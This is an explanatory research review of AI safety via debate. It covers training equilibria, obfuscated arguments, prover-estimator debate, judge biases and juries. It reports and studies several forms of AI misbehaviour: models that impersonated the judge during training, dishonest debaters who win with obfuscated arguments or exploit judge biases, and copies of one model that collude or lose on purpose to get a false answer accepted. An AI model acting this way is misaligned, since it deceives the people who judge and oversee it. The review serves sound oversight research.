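Two debaters can keep a steady win rate while still learning, if both improve at the same pace. To check for this, the Google DeepMind team matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of one run. Later proposers did better against the same critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and later critics did better against the same proposer for about the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through the same strategies.

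This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that training had settled, but it doesn't show that better strategies were impossible. The critic learned to classify solutions well when the team rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it made only slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic may be able to identify a wrong solution without being able to show that it is wrong. Training also settled under a strict word limit, and the critic could win in other ways with a longer one.

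Researchers don't yet agree on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) chose the best of many drafts as a substitute for training. Improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. The Google DeepMind team's preliminary training runs with fixed critics did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic must learn too. One possible explanation for the difference is that choosing among drafts doesn't push the proposer far enough to exploit a fixed critic.

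Hidden-story experiments and mathematics experiments can reveal different things about the equilibrium. With a hidden story, researchers assign one debater to lie on every question, so they can measure whether the liar gains more from training than the honest debater. However, both debaters can quote the story, so a single quotation may expose a lie. In mathematics, the liar can use faulty reasoning that the judge cannot check, which is closer to the danger debate is meant to address. But the proposer keeps lying only if lying earns it more reward, so these experiments show whether training leads to correct answers, not how well a proposer could defend a falsehood if it kept trying to.

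Debate needs both sides to try their hardest to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that do not collude and training them to compete. They also expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. If so, their modest gap between judge and debater would be more realistic than it seems when compared with humans judging a superhuman system.

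A more demanding test would freeze the honest debater and train only the liar. In the invented example at the start of this section, training the liar against the plain honest debater would lower accuracy to 55%, below the 70% at equilibrium. Training only the honest debater against the clumsy liar would raise accuracy to 90%, above the equilibrium. For a fixed judge, the equilibrium must lie between two such results if each training run finds the best possible reply. The main runs described here trained both sides together, so they don't give an upper or lower limit.

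## Arguments too long for either debater to check

A dishonest debater at full strength may be able to win by giving an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the wrong one, even without a falsehood that looks true. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 and 2020, in debates between people about physics.

### The physics debates

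Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted a format in which judges would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. As they explained in *Writeup* (2020), they tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the physics well, but the concepts confused the judges, and the team thought debate had to be able to handle such confusion. They therefore moved from an information gap to a capability gap, years before other researchers made hidden text the standard design.

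Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team adopted a stricter structure. Each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one of the disputed claims. Whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

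The structure exposed a problem with ambiguous words. "The iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it. A dishonest debater could use one meaning to argue that the displacement increases and the other to argue that the water therefore spills over. The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which claim is now in dispute, so a liar has to commit to one meaning or risk giving contradictory answers.

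One weakness remained. If a debater could not find a flaw in an argument, the rules treated the argument as sound.

### One false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) how a liar can exploit this rule with what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has very many steps, and neither debater knows which few are false.

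Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, which nobody had factored when they wrote. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The liar claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but would have to factor the number to say which. In the 2018 complexity result, an honest debater could always find the false half of an argument because the theorem assumed unlimited computing power.

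Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe from logic. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim F. The liar picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The liar can defend each claim the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. This produces four claims, each equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

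A debate follows a single branch of this argument. At each split the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, so the chance of reaching the false claim is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If any guess is wrong, the judge examines a true claim and the liar wins. With independent guesses, catching the lie with 95% probability would take about 3,070 debates, which is more work than checking all 1,024 claims.

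The judge can barely tell a long argument with one false claim from a sound argument of the same length. Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,024 claims is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim. If the judge checks a random claim and finds it true, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.02%. The honest debater can tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

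Long arguments are easier to check if a few mistakes don't matter. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, checking 29 random steps gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong one in a failed argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish trust only in arguments that can tolerate a few mistakes or are small enough to search. They say debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the complexity class MA, not all of PSPACE. MA contains the problems whose written solutions a polynomial-time judge can check using random numbers.

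They don't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a primality test. The physics examples worry them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string, and found no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

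Honest arguments were long too. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been filled in. At the end points, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% certain. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is probably too much to ask. An expert may also have the experience to recognise a bad argument by its messy approach to the problem, but be unable to justify that impression to a layperson.

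This evidence consists of worked examples, with no count of how often such arguments succeed. According to a reply under the post, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The reply adds that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, so it could be rarer in human debates than in debates between AIs.

### Why a short story seldom causes the problem

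In a hidden-text debate, both debaters can read the whole story, so the honest one can nearly always search everything that matters. If the liar makes a false claim about the plot, the honest debater can usually quote a line that contradicts it. If nothing in the story supports the liar's claim, the honest debater can challenge the liar to quote evidence for it.

The debates also last only about three rounds, which is too short for a very long argument. A few short speeches could stand for an argument with a thousand steps if debaters had to split a claim into parts and pursue one of them, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues required this.

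Some true answers in QuALITY debates are hard to prove because they rest on impressions that a reader can't trace to particular words. But the dishonest debater still doesn't have a long argument with an error that nobody can find. Debate's success on QuALITY is therefore almost no evidence about how it would handle obfuscated arguments.

### What a test would need

A proper test would use questions that the debaters can answer confidently but can't easily explain. The dishonest debater would need freedom to choose how to break a question down, a reward for winning, and enough rounds to follow one branch of a large argument to its end. Experimenters would have to confirm that the honest debater knows the answer but can't locate the flaw in its opponent's argument, perhaps by measuring whether it picks the faulty branch more often than chance. They would also need sound arguments of similar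 length, to see whether the judge can tell them from flawed ones.

Factoring would be an easy first test to set up. An experimenter who multiplies two secret primes knows the factors, while the debaters know only that they exist. Physics or research questions would be more informative, because their obfuscated arguments look less suspicious.

None of the 2025 and 2026 debate experiments described so far does all of this. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* varied the length of debates and found that extra rounds helped when optimising the answers had begun to exploit the judge's mistakes. But its tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, where software can check the answers, and a debate with more rounds is not the same as a long argument with a hidden error.

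In Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions more easily than it learned to convince the judge. This may be a sign of the problem, but the strict word limit or the weakness of the judge could also explain it.

### Writing out every step

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the faulty passage in the other's. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved results about a similar procedure in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, as in the earlier example of a circuit with a million gates. Bob can find a wrong step by redoing the work. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against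 a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

A second version allows for human judgments that vary from person to person. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out. She predicts a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters assess that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

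Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long computation, so the theorem assumes that if the probability of every judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgments required grows with K². Because the constants in the proof are very large, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The theorem therefore describes how the number of judgments grows, but does not give a realistic estimate of how many to collect.

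The main limitation is that someone has to write the complete argument in a form people can check. A 2024 forum post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when an AI system's own reasoning is short. Splitting the argument into parts and examining only one branch, the natural fix, brings back the original problem.

### Making the prover find the mistake

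Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the branching and change who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, has to show that Bob's doubts are wrong. Bob, the estimator, only has to be reasonably uncertain. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q smaller claims that together settle it.
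3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The software uses Bob's probabilities to mark each smaller claim true or false at random, then works out whether the original claim would be true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
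5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge, and the person's answer replaces the random result.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If p is Bob's earlier probability, Alice's points in a round are

w × a × (result − p)

where the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight w increases from round to round. Alice also gets a small initial reward when her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

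Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones that a person can judge directly. Nine are true and one is false, but neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, before weighting, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says "too high". She can expect to gain only if she knows which smaller claim is false. If all ten are true and she knows it, she can say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time.

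However, Bob could also use this kind of doubt against a sound argument. Suppose the conclusion requires all ten claims, and all ten are true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives the true conclusion a probability of zero, but he gives each claim a probability of 0.9, so Alice can't find one of the ten where he is wrong by more than 0.1.

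The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims can change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. In the example above, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is instead that most of twelve studies support a drug, and eight of them do, then ρ is only 4, because at least two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to argue that scientific and legal conclusions drawn from many pieces of evidence will often be stable.

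The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a small error Alice catches late can outweigh larger ones that Bob got away with earlier. With d levels of q smaller claims each, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^d when Bob challenges claims at random. If ρ is 4, training on three levels of twelve claims takes roughly 64 debates instead of 1,728. If the conclusion needs every claim, ρ is 12 and both methods need roughly the same number of debates.

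Under the main theorem, if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a stable argument, she can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. Without stability, the protocol may reject true answers, but it still doesn't reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical claims, since proofs often fail if a single step is wrong, and using this protocol for the rest.

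These guarantees apply on average, not to every question. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the proof's upper limit on it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. For twelve claims, 2^(3q) is about 69 billion. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not how to find it. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which was caused by the paper's definition of stability.

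*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies proofs with a single prover, so the judge doesn't depend on an opponent to find mistakes.

### What the safety case leaves to experiment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

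Part of the case compares debate with an ideal but impractical procedure in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following one branch of these arguments. Buhl and colleagues name obfuscated arguments as the main reason it might not. They are optimistic that prover-estimator debate can solve the problem, but they leave blank the part of the case that needs evidence of stability.

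Buhl and colleagues want experiments to test whether obfuscated arguments emerge as predicted, whether instability is a problem in practice, whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, and whether debate measurably improves performance. They note that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple protocols that split claims very little. The safety case also needs evidence that models aren't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of this evidence a major gap.

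Prover-estimator debate also lacks the cross-examination that the physics team introduced. A debater could give a word different meanings in different parts of an argument, as with the iceberg's displacement, and a person who judges only the last claim might not notice.

One experiment, reported in Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), bears on whether training reaches equilibrium. Agents learning to play prover-estimator games settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or on exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training, the usual way of training neural networks, does not reliably produce good behaviour even when the incentives at equilibrium are good. This is a reason not to rely on the theorem alone, though it doesn't show how often a liar would discover obfuscated arguments.

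### Whether a single critic avoids the problem

Elasky and colleagues, who had a critic assess a stronger model's answer for a weaker judge, dismiss the problem in one sentence. They write that it "does not directly apply" to their protocol because the theoretical analysis assumes a single argument, a single rebuttal, and differences in computing power at specific complexity classes.

This reason is weak. Prover-estimator debate can have many rounds, and the physics team's debates had several. The description of a single argument and a single critique better fits the shortened protocol that Elasky and colleagues themselves recommend. Complexity classes make it possible to prove theorems about the problem, but the physics debaters encountered it without using them. The problem arises whenever the critic can't point out the flaw in a wrong answer.

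A better defence is that the critic can show the program is wrong by naming one input that makes it fail, without finding the mistaken step in the proposer's reasoning. The proposers also weren't trained to hide mistakes. But the problem could return if a program fails on only one very rare input, because the critic might suspect an error without being able to find that input.

The critics in the experiment did miss flaws. Most of their errors came from approving wrong answers, especially on the visual puzzles. Obfuscation requires a critic who knows that the answer is wrong but can't show why, so these errors alone don't count as obfuscation.

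The protocol lets a critic disagree without identifying the mistake, and in the successful pairs the judge mostly adopted the critic's view. An honest critic could therefore defeat an obfuscated argument just by saying that the answer is wrong. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct answer, and the judge would be no better able to tell which critic was honest than the judges in the physics debates were.

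## Judges who can be misled

An honest debater who finds the flaw in an argument still has to convince the judge that it is a flaw. Judges have limited attention, prior beliefs and a weakness for confident prose. A debater far more persuasive than any person might learn to win by exploiting these weaknesses rather than by being right. Researchers call this judge hacking, and it has already appeared in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, models trained without a critic wrote text that impersonated the judge.

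Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but this helps only if the opponent can undo whatever misled the judge. If a debater hides a weak case behind jargon, the opponent can point that out. But judges might also have weaknesses, like bugs in a computer program, that let one message affect them so thoroughly that no later reply matters. No debate experiment has found such a weakness in people, but the debaters in these experiments were poorly equipped to look for one.

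*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that standard, a judge's bias does little harm if both sides can use it equally and the truth still wins, but it is dangerous if it helps a false answer more than any argument from the honest debater can help the true one.

### What a hidden story leaves out

Hidden-text debates give a dishonest debater few biases to exploit. Nearly all of Michael and colleagues' judges started out giving each answer close to a 50% chance, and nobody has a political or moral stake in questions such as why a fictional character accepted a mission. The AI debaters were not unusually persuasive either, since human judges were at least as accurate in consultancies with models as in those with skilled people, although these figures come from two different experiments.

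Model judges were easier to mislead because they preferred longer arguments and certain answer positions, were overconfident, and initially paid too little attention to whether quotations were verified. Khan and colleagues corrected for several of these biases, but a debater trained to win could find others that the team had not noticed.

More capable judges seem less prone to some of these biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models that compare pairs of answers. The small Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time when the answers swapped places, while several versions of the stronger MiniMax model still did so 12% to 15% of the time. A measure of how far harmless padding swayed the verdict fell from 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

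### Slanted rhetoric about an unread story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden-text design and found that people are also sensitive to presentation. In the study, 369 people each read one debate, written by language models, about a detective story they had not seen, and chose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a slanted style, such as needless length, technical jargon or fallacious reasoning.

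Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a slanted style, and 50% of the time when the opponent did. Liu and colleagues report this as an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four styles they tested appeared to help, but no style's effect was statistically significant alone.

The experiment didn't test whether an opponent could counter such rhetoric. To create each slanted debate, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never objected to the new jargon or fallacies. An objection might have helped, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, those participants may just have been more careful readers. The researchers also kept only slanted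 debates that had moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, which probably made the effect larger.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may have a strong effect, or two of the stories may just have been easier, since there were only four stories and the order was the same in every debate about a given story. Overall accuracy was only slightly above chance, so judges got little reliable evidence from the arguments, and style may matter less when the evidence is better.

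### People who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do hold strong views. They recruited 68 judges: 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and could ask questions.

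This experiment also had an information gap. For each claim, the researchers searched the web and gave the debaters and consultants a collection of sources to cite, including accurate reports and misinformation. The judges could not read these sources or the scientific articles behind the official answers. They saw only the models' arguments. The study therefore keeps the hidden-text design and adds judges' prior beliefs to it.

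| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points against a non-significant 4.7 for sceptics, because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. In 76 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the right one, and the judge kept the right answer in only 39.5% of them. In the published version of the study, human judges also assess climate claims, and Rahman and colleagues report an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

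Part of this advantage may come from the choice of judges. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates based on how thoughtfully they had taken part. The debate judges therefore had more practice, although their initial verdicts were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies.

The study is also a weaker test of conviction than it seems. Sceptics began almost as accurate as people with mainstream views, so a person's general outlook had little effect on their verdicts about specific claims. Confidence mattered more. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates if their initial confidence was below 40%, but in only 33.3% if it was above 70%. Among judges who started with the right answer, those with high confidence switched to the wrong one in 13.1% of debates, about as often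 as those with low confidence (11.8%).

### No hidden text, and a stronger debater

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied debaters who had no private sources. Claude Opus 4.5 argued from its own knowledge about little-known scientific and technological developments, and 507 people served as judges in five experiments. About half of the people in each experiment started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them.

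Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although the judges became more confident.

These results are less decisive than they look. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly at first and 53 did afterwards. On a question with two options, a group that starts at 41% would move towards 50% just by guessing again, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The consultancy group started ten points higher, and the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Some further support for debate comes from people who read one before discussing it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, although this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. People probably did benefit from the debates, but about four in ten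 were still wrong afterwards.

Of the eight model judges given no prior belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, partly because the five commercial models had already scored between 85% and 93% before the debate.

To make the models more like biased people, the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold a true general belief and half a false one. This lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. After debate, GPT-4o improved by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but the other three commercial models did not improve significantly. When told to hold a false belief, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 16.7% of the time before the debate and 5.6% afterwards. Instructed beliefs imitate real ones imperfectly. The same instructions told the judge to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons, so the results may partly measure how each model balanced two conflicting instructions.

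### Models as stand-ins for people

Many debate experiments use models as judges where the real protocol would use people. Kenton and colleagues describe their judges as stand-ins for humans. But how model judges compare with human ones varies by task. People were more accurate than models in Khan and colleagues' hidden-story debates and about equally accurate in the COVID-19 debates, where GPT-4o scored 69.8%. On the little-known science questions, the commercial models had more knowledge than the people but gained less from the debates.

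People might therefore benefit from debate even when model judges don't, and they might fall for tricks that model judges resist, because judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o was right in up to 78.5% of debates, but its verdicts matched those of the people it imitated only 66.1% of the time. Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Debaters trained against such a judge would mostly learn to exploit the model's weaknesses, and safeguards designed around those weaknesses might not protect people.

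The researchers wrote the true and false statements for the science questions themselves, without having experts verify them. The questions were hard because the facts were unfamiliar, not because they required long reasoning. Although no text was hidden, much of the debaters' advantage still came from knowing facts the judges did not. The paper suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges missing information, and less when they have to give up an existing belief.

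### A few errors in unknown places

Experimenters test one bias at a time, but a debater in training could search for any bias that helps it win. Theorists can ask how many judge mistakes a protocol can tolerate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the human judge as a function that returns an answer to any question. Asking more people averages out random errors but not systematic ones, because people will keep giving the same wrong answer.

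The post assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Choosing μ is difficult because debaters help determine which questions reach the judge. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might steer every debate into that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time.

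In the proposed solution, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. To simulate the worst case, Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the judge's answers to them with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such set of errors. Her argument will fail if it depends on a single judgment that Bob can overrule, but it may survive if it reaches its conclusion by several independent routes.

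To keep Bob from changing his set during the debate, the protocol uses a copy of him, saved at the start, to decide which answers to reject. The judge's side tests the copy on random questions from μ to make sure it doesn't reject too many. But the copy would have to plan its strategy before seeing how the debate develops, which could be very hard, according to the post.

A reader also objected that all the judgments relevant to a particular question may be a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob could reject them all and defeat a true answer. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, but they would then be choosing ε for usefulness instead of safety.

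### Juries

Several judges who make different mistakes might be harder to exploit than one. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The classic argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem. As Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei describe it in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, adding reviewers makes a group more accurate if they judge independently and are each right at least half the time. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71.0%. But if a debater finds an argument that leaves each judge only 40% likely to be right, adding judges makes the group less accurate, and a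 majority of seven is right 29.0% of the time.

Juries of models often share their mistakes. According to *SLMJury* (2026), the benefit of voting depends on the average correlation ρ between the errors of K judges. The variance of the panel's error is proportional to

(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

For independent judges, ρ is zero and the expression is 1/K. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of copies of the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges reduce the variance by only about 4%. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* was 89.61% accurate, 0.06 percentage points better than its best member. Both papers tested ordinary judging tasks, without opposing debaters looking for the jury's weak points.

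A jury also needs protection against a debater who misleads just one member. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted judge can distort a standard poll of model judges without limit, and proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. This method would not help against a trick that works on most of the judges.

The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports a new version of the 2018 image experiment, comparing debate with consultancy and with a simple kind of pooling. As the agents became more capable, a fixed judge became less accurate with consultancy but not with debate. Debate was barely better, though, than averaging the same judge's verdicts over random selections of pixels. The opposing debater seems to have prevented exploitation of the judge but added little else.

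AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists confidence weighting, pooled judgments and discussion between raters as open questions. The experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 provide some early evidence on all three. When the researchers combined human verdicts by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. But individuals in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so pooling added only about one to four percentage points. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

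In each model jury, the researchers instructed a narrow majority of judges to hold either the true or the false belief. If no judge changed its mind, half of the juries would be wrong, regardless of size. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate, their accuracy was 53.8%, not significantly better than before the debate. When the copies had to discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority often gave way, whether or not they were right. When agreement was optional, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

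Juries that combined different models with different personas did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries of this kind from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment varied models and personas together, so it's unclear which of the two helped. It also didn't test debaters that were trying to exploit a jury, which is the case the proposal is meant for.

### Debaters who cooperate

An opponent protects the judge only if it tries to win. The two debaters are usually copies of one model. If that model had goals of its own, both copies might benefit from the judge accepting a particular false answer. The copy defending the correct answer could then lose on purpose by leaving out the decisive evidence. A zero-sum reward penalises this during training, but a model might accept the penalty to pursue another goal.

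In Irving and colleagues' original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so two cooperating copies could give the same wrong one and leave the judge no dispute to decide. Most experiments prevent this by assigning opposing answers, so they can't measure how often it would happen. Even with assigned answers, models don't always oppose each other without prompting. In the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers told each debater to keep to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. Such agreement would probably favour the truth, but some of the opposition in these experiments came from the instructions instead of from competition.

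Deliberate losing would be hard to recognise in a transcript. In hidden-story debates, judges most often went wrong because the correct side had missed or misused evidence, and a reader can't tell whether a debater overlooked a passage or withheld it. There is no particular reason to suspect the models in these experiments of losing deliberately, since they were told to win a single debate and had no evident stake in a wrong verdict. For the same reason, their behaviour is little evidence about models that do have such a stake. Average accuracy could also hide the problem, because if two copies cooperated on one question in a thousand, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if that question was the most important one.
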